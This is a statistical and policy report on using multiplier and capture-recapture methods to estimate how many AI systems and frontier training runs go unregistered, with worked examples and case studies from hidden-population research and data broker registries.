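For example, a registry lists 600 systems, and a random survey finds that 90 of 110 systems are registered. The method gives 133 unregistered systems, with a 95 per cent interval of about 80 to 215 for sampling error. If the regulator thinks θ lies between 1 and 4, the estimate becomes 133 to 533, or roughly 80 to 860 with sampling error included. A survey ten times the size would bring the wider range closer to 133 to 533 but could not narrow it further. The regulator should choose the range for θ before it sees the results, because otherwise it could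 pick a value to get almost any estimate it wanted.

Published analyses usually express dependence as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of appearing on a list divided by the chance of not appearing, and the odds ratio is the odds for those on another list divided by the odds for everyone else. The odds ratio is close to θ in a small survey but further from 1 than θ in a large one. If a survey included 45 per cent of registered systems and 15 per cent of unregistered ones, θ would be 3 and the odds ratio 4.6.

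Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how to argue for a range. They estimated civilian deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war from four lists that together recorded 4,400 victims. Two of the lists came from refugee interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch. The researchers thought these two lists were roughly independent, because the organisations had worked in similar places and made no overt effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. They estimated 9,691 deaths on that assumption.

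But Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly based on reports of abuses, so victims on its list might have been more likely to appear on the other list. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with increasingly strong dependence. The estimate rose by a third, to 12,942, at the strongest dependence they tried, an odds ratio of about 1.4. That is a fairly mild association, and the one between being registered and being surveyed could easily be stronger among AI developers.

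Sun and colleagues built the range into the confidence interval. The three Brussels lists contained 306 different people. When they assumed that every pair of lists had an odds ratio between 1 and 3, one of their two methods gave a 95 per cent interval of 425 to 617 injectors. Allowing odds ratios of up to 10 widened the interval to 454 to 1,284. For AI registration, nobody has published a value of θ or an odds ratio, so any range would have to come from judgement or additional data.

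### Adding a third list

*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) says dependence is commonly dealt with either by measuring every characteristic that affects the lists, as in stratification, or by collecting more lists. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, checking whether sources are dependent always requires at least one more source. In Brussels, for example, the fieldwork survey and the records of a crisis centre gave an estimate of 272 injectors. The third list helped show that this was probably too low, because the three lists together already contained 306.

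In the next example, a country has 1,000 AI systems, 600 of them registered, and θ is 3. Journalists have compiled a catalogue of systems they know about, and researchers have matched all three lists by name.

| | Survey and catalogue | Survey only | Catalogue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 135 | 135 | 165 | 165 |
| Unregistered | 12 | 48 | 68 | unknown |

The survey includes 270 registered and 60 unregistered systems, so the multiplier method estimates 133 unregistered systems. The survey and catalogue have already found 128 between them, which should make the regulator doubt the estimate. The catalogue also allows the regulator to estimate the missing part of θ, the share of unregistered systems that the survey includes. The survey includes 12 of the catalogue's 80 unregistered systems, or 15 per cent. If it includes the same share of all unregistered systems, there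 are 60 divided by 0.15, or 400, which is the correct number.

Analysts usually do this with a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each number in the table as a sum of terms:

log(expected number) = a + b₁R + b₂S + b₃C + c₁RS + c₂RC + c₃SC + dRSC

R, S and C are 1 if a system is in the registry, survey and catalogue respectively, and 0 if not. The b terms reflect the size of each list. The c terms allow each pair of lists to overlap more or less than they would by chance, so we no longer have to assume that the registry and survey are independent. The last term, d, allows the association between two lists to depend on whether a system is on the third. For systems on none of the lists, every term except a is zero.

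The model has eight unknown constants, but the table has only seven known numbers. Analysts normally solve this by setting d, the highest-order interaction, to zero. Here that means assuming that the survey and the catalogue are associated to the same degree among unregistered systems as among registered ones. The number of systems on no list is then:

odds ratio among registered systems × (survey only × catalogue only)/(both)

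with the numbers in brackets taken from the unregistered row. Among registered systems, the odds ratio is (135 × 165)/(135 × 165), or 1. The formula gives 48 × 68/12, or 272 systems on no list, and adding the 128 already found brings the number of unregistered systems to 400.

The table would look the same if the assumption were wrong. For example, journalists and survey teams might both find well-known unregistered systems more easily than obscure ones. If the odds ratio among unregistered systems were 3, there would be 944 unregistered systems in total, 816 of them on no list. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), which examines estimates of modern slavery, confirms that no test can show whether the highest-order interaction is zero.

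Jones and colleagues show how much this can matter, using records of 192,551 people in England who took opiates or crack cocaine and appeared in treatment, arrest or probation records in 2009–10. Among people in treatment, arrest and probation were strongly associated, with an odds ratio of 4.1. Among those not in treatment, 4,491 appeared only in the arrest records, 14,038 only in the probation records and 349 in both. The estimated number of people missing from all the records is 180,600 if arrest and probation were unrelated in this untreated group, and 734,500 if they were as strongly associated as in the treated group.

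The estimated totals are therefore 373,200 and 927,000. Two other models that also fitted the data perfectly gave 288,000 and 404,000. The standard rule, which sets the highest-order interaction to zero, gives 927,000. That is more than three times the published estimate, and experts considered it infeasible. Adding prison records made the problem worse, with the best-fitting model giving 1,614,000.

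Referrals are one reason the standard rule fails. Jones and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 in which two of the lists referred people to the third. The standard formula gives about 174,000 when applied to their figures. In a second simulation, which combined a referral with other dependence between the lists, the formula gives about 307,000. An AI survey that topped up its sample from both the registry and the journalists' catalogue would resemble the first simulation.

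Choosing the best-fitting model does not solve the problem either. When Sun and colleagues simulated data resembling the Brussels lists and selected models by a standard measure of fit, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true number at most about 80 per cent of the time.

Adding more lists always leaves one more constant than there are known numbers. Four lists give 15 known numbers for 16 constants, and the assumption becomes harder to judge because it concerns ratios of odds ratios. With the four Kosovo lists, the assumption raised the estimate from 9,691 deaths to 16,941, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume that two particular lists were independent, because they could check that against what they knew about the interviewers' methods.

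A regulator with a third list could do the same by choosing the pair of lists it understood best. But it would have to match systems by name, so developers could no longer answer anonymously, as they can with the multiplier method.

### Random audits

The regulator can avoid making assumptions about θ by drawing a random sample independently of the registry, as Doerfler and colleagues did with Atlanta's cancer patients. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) states that this kind of design is generally recognised as the "only sure-fire way" to guarantee independence.

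Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call such a sample an anchor stream in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*. Their example is a retirement community where residents can volunteer for a disease test. When voluntary testing closes, staff also test a random sample from the full list of residents. In simulations, combining the two sources gave much more precise estimates than using the random sample alone.

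An AI registry would take the place of the volunteers, and compulsory audits could supply the random sample. If auditors examined one system in ten, chosen at random from a complete list, and found 40 unregistered ones, the estimated total would be about 400 unregistered systems. The design's variance formula gives a standard error of 60, or more if the auditors sampled whole companies instead of individual systems.

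Lyles and colleagues set four conditions, and audit powers would help with some more than others. First, the people selected must not hear about the test until the voluntary programme has closed, so the regulator would have to fix its registry count before announcing the audits. Second, the results must be recorded and linked to individuals, which auditors could do by noting the name of each system. Third, refusals must be negligible. Legal powers would help most here, because if half of the unregistered developers refused and all the registered ones agreed, θ would be 2 and the estimate would fall to 200. Fourth, the test must be free of errors. An auditor who overlooked one unregistered system in five would produce an estimate 20 per cent too low.

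The design also needs a complete list of developers, which audit powers do not provide. The EU's requests for information went only to developers the AI Office already knew, and the Illinois audits cover only large ones. Sampling from the company register instead would waste most of the audits on companies that develop no AI.

A more practical option may be to audit organisations that use AI in sectors where every organisation needs a licence. A health regulator, for example, should have a complete list of licensed hospitals and could require a random tenth of them to report every AI system they use. The estimate would cover only systems used in hospitals, and the researchers would have to adjust for widely used systems being more likely to appear in the sample. A system used in a single hospital would have a 10 per cent chance of appearing, but one used in ten hospitals would have a 65 per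 cent chance.

Where an audit is possible, it can also correct for errors in the other sources. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, extended the method to cancer reports that sometimes wrongly flagged a recurrence. Similarly, if auditors checked 60 registry entries and found that six had closed or never belonged there, the regulator would count only 90 per cent of the registry. Ge and colleagues also show that researchers can merge several sources into one list before comparing it with the random sample, however closely those sources depend on one another. A regulator could therefore combine its registry with a voluntary survey and the journalists' catalogue without modelling how they overlap.

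A regulator could also use a small audit to estimate θ for a larger voluntary survey of the same population. If the audit gave an estimate of 400 unregistered systems and the survey gave 133, θ would be about 3, and the regulator could multiply later survey estimates by 3 until the next audit. This would work only if registered and unregistered developers' willingness to answer changed little between audits. The value would also be rough. If the audit estimate had a standard error of 60, θ could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.9, even before allowing for sampling error in the survey.

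## How the method has performed in other hidden populations

A regulator that cannot run an audit has to judge the likely errors partly from experience elsewhere. The multiplier method has been used widely, but tests of its accuracy are much harder to find. *Availability and Quality of Size Estimations of Female Sex Workers* counts 29 low- and middle-income countries that used the method for sex workers between 2010 and 2014, 31 for men who have sex with men, and 23 for people who inject drugs.

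Researchers can check a multiplier estimate by looking for signs of bias within the study, comparing the estimate with others for the same population, or comparing it with a known total. Signs of bias can show that an assumption has failed, but their absence doesn't show that it holds, because the data don't include people whom neither source reached. If two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one is wrong, but agreement proves little when both rely on the same survey. Only comparison with a known total shows the size and direction of the error. Such field tests appear to be rare, because researchers normally use the method on populations that nobody can count.

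### Signs of bias at nine sites in Zimbabwe

*Assessing Bias in Population Size Estimates Among Hidden Populations* (Chabata, Fearon and colleagues, 2020) estimated the number of sex workers in nine small towns and truck stops. The list was the attendance record of a clinic programme, which gave each woman an identifier so that staff could count her only once. The share came from respondent-driven surveys in late 2013, in which 153 to 220 women at each site reported whether they had attended in the previous six months.

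| Site | Women at the clinic | Share attending | Estimated total | 95% interval | Share settled | Chains agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 20.3% | 281 | 133–407 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 100 | 25.0% | 400 | 225–566 | No | No |
| 3 | 111 | 46.1% | 241 | 166–311 | No | No |
| 4 | 372 | 68.7% | 541 | 455–619 | No | No |
| 5 | 84 | 20.6% | 408 | 93–722 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 28 | 14.3% | 194 | 62–325 | Yes | Yes |
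| 7 | 34 | 11.0% | 310 | 162–458 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 46 | 16.7% | 275 | 101–449 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 165 | 20.5% | 805 | 456–1,142 | No | No |

The last two columns give the results of two checks on the survey. For a convergence plot, researchers recalculate the share as each new participant joins and see whether it settles. For a bottleneck plot, they do this separately for each seed's chain of recruits. If the chains end at different values, the population may consist of groups that rarely mix, and recruitment may have stayed within some of them.

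At seven sites, the share of participants who had attended the clinic was still falling when recruitment stopped. This was probably because 38 of the 56 seeds were clinic users who then recruited others, even though Chabata and colleagues had avoided finding seeds through the clinic. Longer recruitment chains would probably have lowered the share and raised the estimates. For instance, if the share at site 9 had settled at 15 per cent, the estimate would have been 1,100 instead of 805. A survey of AI developers could easily start with the same bias, because the developers whom researchers already know are probably the ones who register.

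A third check, recruitment homophily, divides how often women recruited others with the same attendance status by how often they would have done so by chance, so a ratio of 1 means no tendency to recruit similar people. The ratio was 1.4 at site 1 and between 0.9 and 1.2 elsewhere. Only site 6 passed all three checks, but its clinic had seen just 28 women, and the upper bound of its interval is more than five times the lower bound.

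Chabata and colleagues also compared clinic users in the survey with the clinic's records. The two groups were similar in age, education and HIV status, but 84 per cent of those in the survey had lived at the site for at least two years, compared with 75 per cent of those in the records, so the survey had probably recruited too few newcomers. A regulator could make the same comparison using developer size. If small developers had 30 per cent of the systems on the registry but only 10 per cent of the registered systems in the survey, the survey would have included too few small developers. The regulator couldn't make this comparison for unregistered systems because it would have no records of them, just as nobody in Zimbabwe had records of the women who stayed away from the clinic.

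The researchers concluded that most of the estimates were probably too low, but they could not determine the overall direction of the error. Women might have misremembered when they attended or miscounted their contacts, and some had probably moved. The researchers also could not test independence directly. To check whether women recruited at random, they would have needed to know about everyone each woman could have recruited.

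The published intervals do not account for any of these errors. At site 9, the estimate implies that 640 women had not attended the clinic. If women who had attended were twice as likely to join the survey as women who had not, then 1,280 had not attended and the total was 1,445, above the interval's upper limit of 1,142.

Some of the intervals are doubtful even as measures of random error. Chabata and colleagues did not check the design effect for clinic attendance. Their standard errors imply values between about 1.5 and 3.3 at seven of the sites, close to what planners usually assume, but about 7 at site 5 and 0.6 at site 7. A design effect of 0.6 would mean that recruitment through friends gave a more precise estimate than a simple random sample, which is hard to believe.

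Site 4 has the most precise total, with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent either way. But subtracting the 372 women who attended leaves an estimated 169 who did not, with an interval of 83 to 247, or nearly 50 per cent either way.

### Several estimates of the same population

One survey can produce several estimates if it asks about several lists. If the method's assumptions hold for every list, the estimates should differ only by chance. In practice, they have often differed by far more than chance would explain.

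| Population | Lowest multiplier estimate | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who have sex with men, Tbilisi | 988 | 22,859 | 23 |
| Sex workers, Port Moresby | 3,907 | 32,532 | 8 |
| Men who have sex with men and transgender women, Port Moresby | 501 | 18,644 | 37 |
| Men aged 18–29 who have sex with men, Bouaké | 473 | 3,873 | 8 |

The Tbilisi figures come from *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men in Tbilisi* (Sulaberidze, Mirzazadeh and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed 210 men in the Georgian capital about four dating apps and websites, a health centre, and bracelets that outreach workers had given out. The highest estimate came from the app Hornet, which had 162 users in the city, but only 0.7 per cent of the men surveyed used it, equivalent to one or two men. If 1.4 per cent had used it, the estimate would have halved. Sulaberidze and colleagues had chosen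 the sample size for a different method, and they warned that the app estimates depended on the accuracy of the user counts.

The lowest estimate, 988, may have a simpler explanation. The paper describes the distribution of 500 bracelets, but its calculation divides a count of 96 by the 9.7 per cent of men who had received one. Dividing 500 by the same share would give about 5,150. The correct figure depends on how many bracelets reached eligible men, so an error in that count could account for a fivefold difference.

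In *Kuantim mi tu (“Count me too”)*, Weikum, Kelly-Hanku and colleagues (2019) combined a survey of 673 sex workers in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, with a count of key rings given out, the HIV testing records of four organisations, and the membership of a community group. To confirm that they had received a key ring, participants had to show it or pick it out from several others. Distributors received a flat fee, so they had no reason to exaggerate how many they had given away.

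The key rings gave an estimate of 16,053 women, with an interval of 8,232 to 23,874. The community group's membership gave 32,532, with an interval of 30,324 to 34,743. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them doesn't contain the true number. One possible reason is that the membership list was out of date and still counted women who had left the city, who would not be in the survey.

Weikum and colleagues discarded some of the clinic results because their intervals were very wide or their totals implausibly low. They presented the strongest estimates to the health department, community organisations, donors and UN agencies, who agreed on the key-ring figure. In the smaller city of Mount Hagen, key rings implied that 41 per cent of adult women were sex workers. The researchers rejected that as unreasonably high and used a clinic's records, which gave 17 per cent. Such screening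 removes absurd results, but it also means that the published figures are plausible partly because people selected them for plausibility. A regulator would have less basis for screening estimates of AI systems, since nobody knows what number would be absurd.

Comparisons over time are difficult too. A 2006 survey in Port Moresby estimated that there were 4,212 sex workers, about a quarter of the new figure. Weikum and colleagues pointed to the city's growth since then. But their clinic-based estimates for a single year ranged from 3,907 to 18,773, so switching lists could produce a similar jump even if the population stayed the same. A regulator who wants to know whether evasion is rising would need to keep both the list and the survey method the same.

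*Bayesian Estimation of MSM Population Size in Côte d'Ivoire* (Datta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) used 19 multiplier estimates from five areas of the country. In Bouaké, the estimate was 473 men using attendance at a social event, 747 using a clinic, 831 using a distributed object, and 3,873 using membership of a non-governmental organisation. Datta and colleagues noted that the last figure was imprecise, but even the lower end of its interval, 2,536, is more than twice the upper end of any of the others. The social event gave the lowest estimate in four of the five areas. One possible reason is that men who go to parties are also more likely to join a survey through friends, which would make the share of respondents who attended too high and the estimate too low.

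Datta and colleagues also considered whether extra overlap between the lists and the survey had made the estimates for small areas too high, but it would have made them too low.

### When a different method disagrees

For each population, the estimates in the table above all use the same survey, so a fault in that survey would affect all of them. Sharifi, Karamouzian and colleagues (2017) made a more independent comparison in *Population size estimation of female sex workers in Iran*. They recruited 1,337 sex workers for the multiplier estimates and asked them to guess how many sex workers there were in their city. A separate survey of 6,945 members of the public provided a network scale-up estimate, based on how many sex workers people said they knew.

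| Method | Estimate for the study cities | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 19,800 | 10,900–38,100 |
| Network scale-up | 98,500 | 87,000–109,400 |
| Sex workers' own guesses | 152,200 | 93,400–214,300 |

Sharifi and colleagues thought the multiplier estimate was low because the sources were not independent. One of their lists was an earlier survey, and they recruited for the new survey at the same facilities. But the other two figures can't be used as benchmarks. The scale-up estimate depends on how many people know that an acquaintance sells sex, and the researchers nearly doubled it to allow for those who don't know. They also capped the guesses at 3 per cent of the women in each city.

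Multiplying the low estimate by five, the ratio between the scale-up and multiplier totals, would be unsafe because the ratio varied widely between cities. In Kermanshah, the multiplier method gave 70 women and scale-up gave 4,000. In Sari, the multiplier estimate was the higher one, at 4,700 compared with 1,500 from scale-up. For AI, a correction measured in one country or sector might similarly make the estimate for another one worse.

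Agreement between methods can be just as hard to interpret. *Using data from respondent-driven sampling studies* compared the multiplier method with two network-based methods for people who inject drugs in the Kohtla-Järve region of Estonia, and found some agreement. However, all three methods used respondent-driven survey data, so they could have missed the same people. The clinic count might also have missed patients who received HIV treatment at other hospitals. If those patients reported their treatment in the survey, the multiplier estimate would be too low.

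### Combining the estimates

Researchers often combine inconsistent estimates. Sulaberidze and colleagues took the median of ten estimates and reported 5,100 men, with a range of 3,243 to 9,088. The median limits the influence of extreme results such as the one from Hornet. But nine of the ten estimates used the survey of 210 men, so if it missed less visible men, most of them could be too low. The median also depends on which methods researchers include. Without the participants' own guesses, it would have been 4,385.

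*A Bayesian approach to synthesize estimates of the size of hidden populations* proposes the Anchored Multiplier, which gives more weight to more precise estimates. As *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains, researchers begin with a prior estimate, called the anchor, perhaps from an earlier study. They then fit a beta distribution to each new estimate, narrower for narrower intervals, and use these to update the anchor.

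A beta distribution describes a share between 0 and 1, and it can be treated as a tally of people who do and do not belong to the group. In a simplified version of the calculation, updating means adding the tallies. Suppose the anchor estimate is that 2 per cent of a city's adults inject drugs, and it carries the weight of a sample in which 10 of 500 people inject. One multiplier gives 3 per cent, with the weight of 60 out of 2,000, and another gives 1 per cent, with the weight of 5 out of 500. The combined tally is 75 out of 3,000, or 2.5 per cent.

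The 95 per cent interval for the combined share runs from about 2.0 to 3.1 per cent. The intervals for the two multipliers, about 2.3 to 3.8 per cent and 0.3 to 2.0 per cent, do not overlap. The combined interval is narrower than either, even though the two estimates contradict each other. The Anchored Multiplier has a variance-adjusted version that widens the interval when the estimates disagree. In San Francisco, this version gave similar central estimates to the basic one but wider intervals.

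The basic version of the method estimated that drug injectors made up 2.4 per cent of San Francisco's adults in 2005, 2.1 per cent in 2009 and 2.3 per cent in 2012. Other methods had not shown such a stable population. The population may really have been stable, but anchoring each year's estimate to similar figures from the literature would also make the estimates more alike.

The choice of anchor can cause other problems. *Population size estimation of transgender women and men in Bhutan* used the range of the four estimates it was combining as the prior, and treated every value in that range as equally likely. If all four estimates were too low, this prior would rule out the true number. *Triangulating Truth and Reaching Consensus on Population Size, Prevalence, and More* used figures that stakeholders had agreed on five years earlier without empirical data. This makes the role of judgement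 explicit, but an old consensus can influence what looks like a new measurement.

Weighting by precision also assumes that the intervals are right. In Port Moresby, the estimate based on the community group's membership would dominate the combined result because its interval was only about 7 per cent either side, even though a simple random sample of 673 women would have given an interval more than three times as wide. A regulator would also need to adapt the Anchored Multiplier, because AI systems are not part of a larger population of known size, in the way that people who inject drugs are part of a city's adult population.

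Flynn and Gustafson combine estimates without an anchor, using what they call the weighted multiplier method. They arrange the population as a tree, with the whole population at the root and each branch leading to a smaller group. They have counts for some of the groups at the ends. Dividing one of these counts by the share at each branch on the path back to the root gives an estimate of the total.

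In the earlier example, large and small developers each had half of the 100 AI systems. The registry listed 45 from large developers, a share of 90 per cent, and 15 from small ones, a share of 30 per cent, so the two paths give:

45 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9) = 100

15 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3) = 100

With real survey data the two results would differ. Flynn and Gustafson therefore simulate the shares, as they do for a single list, and calculate a total along each path every time. This shows how much each path's estimate varies and whether the estimates tend to rise and fall together. With two paths, the weight on path 1 that gives the smallest variance is:

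w = (V₂ − C)/(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and C is their covariance. If the standard errors are 10 for path 1 and 20 for path 2, and the estimates are uncorrelated, path 1 gets a weight of 0.8. If their correlation is 0.5, C is 100 and path 1 gets all the weight, because path 2 adds no useful information. A higher correlation would give path 2 a negative weight. In practice, the method uses logarithms of the estimates to make the calculation more stable.

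Flynn and Gustafson applied this method to people with hepatitis C in Scotland in 2009, using five paths. The combined estimate was 56,813, with an interval of 41,788 to 82,384, while an earlier Bayesian analysis had given 46,657. One path received 58 per cent of the weight, and another received a slightly negative weight. The dominant path was more precise because it was short and so involved fewer uncertain shares, but a short path can be just as biased as a long one.

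### Why averaging leaves a shared bias

Each estimate can be written as the true total N plus a bias b and a random error e. If the weights w add up to 1, the combined estimate is:

N + Σwb + Σwe

Random errors tend to cancel as researchers combine more estimates, if the errors are not too closely related. If every estimate has the same bias, their weighted average has that bias too, whatever the weights are. Biases in opposite directions could cancel, but researchers would need to know the biases to choose weights that cancel them.

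The earlier invented country with 200 AI systems shows how this could happen. The survey could reach the developers of 140 systems, including all 84 on the registry. Suppose it also asks about a trade association, whose members have 70 of the reachable systems, and a security scheme that covers 35. The survey would find shares of 60, 50 and 25 per cent. All three lists give the same total:

84 ÷ 0.6 = 70 ÷ 0.5 = 35 ÷ 0.25 = 140

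All three estimates are 140, and all of them leave out the 60 systems that the survey could not reach. Any weighted average is also 140, and combining the estimates may narrow the interval around the wrong number. Dependence has a similar effect if members of all three lists are equally keen to answer surveys.

Additional lists are still useful for finding errors that affect only some of them. If the registry led to an estimate of 140 systems and the trade association's list led to 220, the regulator would know that at least one estimate was wrong. A list of developers who have little to do with the regulator is more likely to expose a problem than another list of well-known companies. Chabata and colleagues recommend using more than one multiplier, and suggest using the lowest and highest estimates from several methods as confidence bounds. Those bounds can still miss the true number if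 every method is biased the same way.

### Tests against a known total

In computer simulations, the true total is known because the researchers choose it. Flynn and Gustafson simulated a population of 1,000, with 10,000 runs for each setting. The better version of the weighted method had a typical error of about 2.4 per cent with surveys of 50 people and about 0.9 per cent with surveys of 1,000.

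These results show that the calculation works when its inputs are sound. The simulated surveys drew from the true shares, so they contained random error but no bias. Flynn and Gustafson name unrepresentative samples and errors in the counts as common problems that their method does not measure. A simulation in which registered developers were three times as likely to answer the survey would show the bias the algebra predicts, but not whether real developers behave that way.

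The Tbilisi study used real populations of known size, but only to check network scale-up. Sulaberidze and colleagues asked the public how many people they knew in 24 such groups, then dropped four for which the method performed badly. Estimates for the other 20 ranged from 54 to 144 per cent of the true size. Dropping the worst results makes the method look more accurate, and even the remaining estimates could be wrong by nearly half.

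A random audit of licensed hospitals would allow a comparable test of the multiplier method, but the regulator would still have to judge whether developers in other sectors behave the same way.

### Registries of data brokers

Data broker registries may be the closest institutional precedent for an incomplete AI registry. Data brokers collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Like AI developers, they must register themselves with a regulator that may not know they exist. The Record's *Delete-your-data laws have a perennial problem* reported in 2023 that California's registry listed 528 brokers, although the state had expected about 1,000. Another 144 had started registering but had not finished.

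The 53 per cent registration rate for brokers in California is uncertain. The state called its figure for the number of brokers a "rough estimate", and had based it partly on a marketing agency's claim that more than 4,000 brokers operated worldwide. Many kinds of broker are also exempt from the California law. In Vermont, officials had expected between 400 and 1,200 brokers, and 134 registered in the first few months, which is between 11 and 34 per cent of the number expected.

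Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) later compared registrations across four states' registries and found 750 different brokers.

| State | Brokers missing from its registry | Share of the 750 registered |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 61% |
| Vermont | 309 | 59% |
| Oregon | 475 | 37% |
| Texas | 524 | 30% |

These percentages are not compliance rates, because a broker that handles only Texans' data has no duty to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have since left the business. But the 750 also exclude companies that have failed to register anywhere, which Privacy Rights Clearinghouse thinks should remain a main target for enforcement.

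Timing and matching also affected the figures. The researchers collected the data in early April 2025, and by June California's registry had grown by nearly 100 entries to 522. EFF, the digital rights organisation that worked on the analysis, later added that one company listed as missing from Vermont's registry had registered there in January.

A similar comparison makes it possible to estimate how many brokers were on no list. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) found 528 brokers registered in California, 481 in Vermont, 218 in Texas and 191 in Oregon, or 764 after removing duplicates. If registration in one state had no connection with registration in another, the total N would satisfy:

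1 − 764/N = (1 − 528/N)(1 − 481/N)(1 − 218/N)(1 − 191/N)

The equation sets the share of brokers on no list equal to the chance of missing all four lists. Solving it gives about 840 brokers, of which only about 76 would be unregistered everywhere. That estimate is probably too low, because a company with a conscientious legal department is likely to register wherever it has to. Brokers that operate in only one state have the opposite effect and raise the estimate.

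The same study found 1,759 brokers on lists kept by ten commercial services that help people remove their personal data. That is more than twice the estimate of 840, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The services seem to identify many brokers by their websites, and one company can run several. Some of the listed brokers may also be exempt from the state laws.

Even companies that register may give the regulator unreliable information. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that only 9 per cent of California's 522 registered brokers fully met the state's transparency requirements. CalPrivacy, the state regulator, warned in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that some brokers were submitting incorrect details, which can cost them $200 a day. Such errors do not change the number of entries, but they could distort an estimate that divides the registry into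 groups, because an AI developer that gave the wrong size or sector would be counted in the wrong group.

The removal services' lists could serve as the sampling frame for a multiplier estimate. Researchers would draw brokers from them at random, exclude those with no duty to register in California, and check how many of the rest were on the state's registry, all without relying on the brokers' own answers. They would first have to find out how the services compile their lists, because a service that copied names from the state registries would include too many registered brokers and make the estimate too low.

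## Counting unreported frontier training runs

A frontier training run here means one that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level that triggers notification in the EU. These runs are rarer and harder to detect than data brokers, which number in the hundreds and many of which researchers can find through their websites. Sometimes only the developer's staff and the chip supplier know that a run took place.

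The case for applying the multiplier method to these runs has five premises:

1. The registry counts each registered run once and includes nothing outside the definition.
2. Every unregistered run belongs to a developer the survey could reach.
3. Developers answer truthfully.
4. A developer's chance of answering does not depend on whether it has registered its runs.
5. The survey covers enough runs to give a useful estimate.

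If all five assumptions hold, dividing the registry count by the share of surveyed runs that are registered gives a sound estimate of the total. The assumption about the survey's reach is the weakest, because a developer that hides a run from the regulator has the same reasons to hide it from a survey.

### Deciding which runs to count

Developers can calculate how much compute a training run used by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the time it ran, as Heim and Koessler (2024) do in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so about 53,000 of them could reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a week.

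Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its largest model, or 7.1 × 10²³ if the chips had run at full speed. Both figures are far below the 10²⁵ threshold, but a run close to the threshold could fall on either side of it depending on which measure is used.

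A bigger dispute concerns which operations to count. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used for pre-training, for generating synthetic training data, and for post-training, which includes fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to update the total each time. They put fine-tuning at about 1 per cent of pre-training compute in most cases, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the threshold if fine-tuning added 1 per cent, but would cross it if fine-tuning added 14 per cent. Those figures date from 2024, and the reasoning models released since then rely much more on post-training.

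Research runs could distort the count even more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training of its models. It also calculates that a laboratory with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Some experiments may therefore pass 10²⁵ FLOP without leading to a product.

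Like other exempt systems, these experiments would inflate the estimate if the survey counted them. Suppose a registry covers only models for sale and lists 30 runs, and a survey finds nine registered runs, one illegally unregistered run and ten exempt experiments. The estimate is about 37 unregistered runs if the survey counts the experiments and about three if it doesn't.

### Ten runs out of about 33

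The estimate of three unregistered runs is very uncertain because the survey covered only ten runs. Nine of those ten were registered, and the registry lists 30 runs, so the estimated total is 30 divided by 0.9, or about 33. The exact 95 per cent binomial interval for the registered share is 55.5 to 99.7 per cent. This gives a total between about 30 and 54, so the number of unregistered runs could be anywhere from almost none to about 24.

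In a population this small, it is better to replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which describes drawing without repeats. If there are M registered and U unregistered runs, the chance that a survey of n runs includes exactly k unregistered ones is:

C(U, k) × C(M, n − k) ÷ C(M + U, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To find the upper limit, the researchers increase U until the chance of a survey finding no more than one unregistered run falls below 2.5 per cent. That chance is 2.6 per cent with 21 unregistered runs and 2.2 per cent with 22, so the upper limit is 21 unregistered runs, or 51 runs in total. The lower limit is 31 in total, because the survey has already found one unregistered run.

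| Registered, out of 10 | Estimated total | Binomial range | Range without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30–43 | 30–41 |
| 9 | 33 | 30–54 | 31–51 |
| 8 | 38 | 31–68 | 32–64 |

The correction is modest because a survey of ten runs covers less than a third of the population. It matters more in a larger survey. If 18 of 20 runs were registered, the binomial range would be 30 to 44 runs, and the range for sampling without repeats would be 32 to 40.

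The regulator can realistically survey every developer it already knows. The 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP on a public list kept by Epoch AI come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Surveying only some of the 12 would save little work and lose a lot of information, because runs by the same company probably have the same registration status. If the survey picked developers at random and asked about all their models, a correlation of 0.5 in registration status within companies would give a design effect of about 2.8, so ten runs would provide less information than four independent ones.

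Once the regulator has asked every known developer about all of its training runs, it can count the unregistered runs without a multiplier. The remaining errors come from false answers and from developers the regulator does not know about.

### A developer that no survey can reach

Suppose the 33 runs in the example all belong to companies the survey can reach, and a secret state project has carried out another six, for a true total of 39. The survey would still find nine out of ten runs registered, and the estimated total would still be 33, because the method estimates F × N, the number of runs within the survey's reach.

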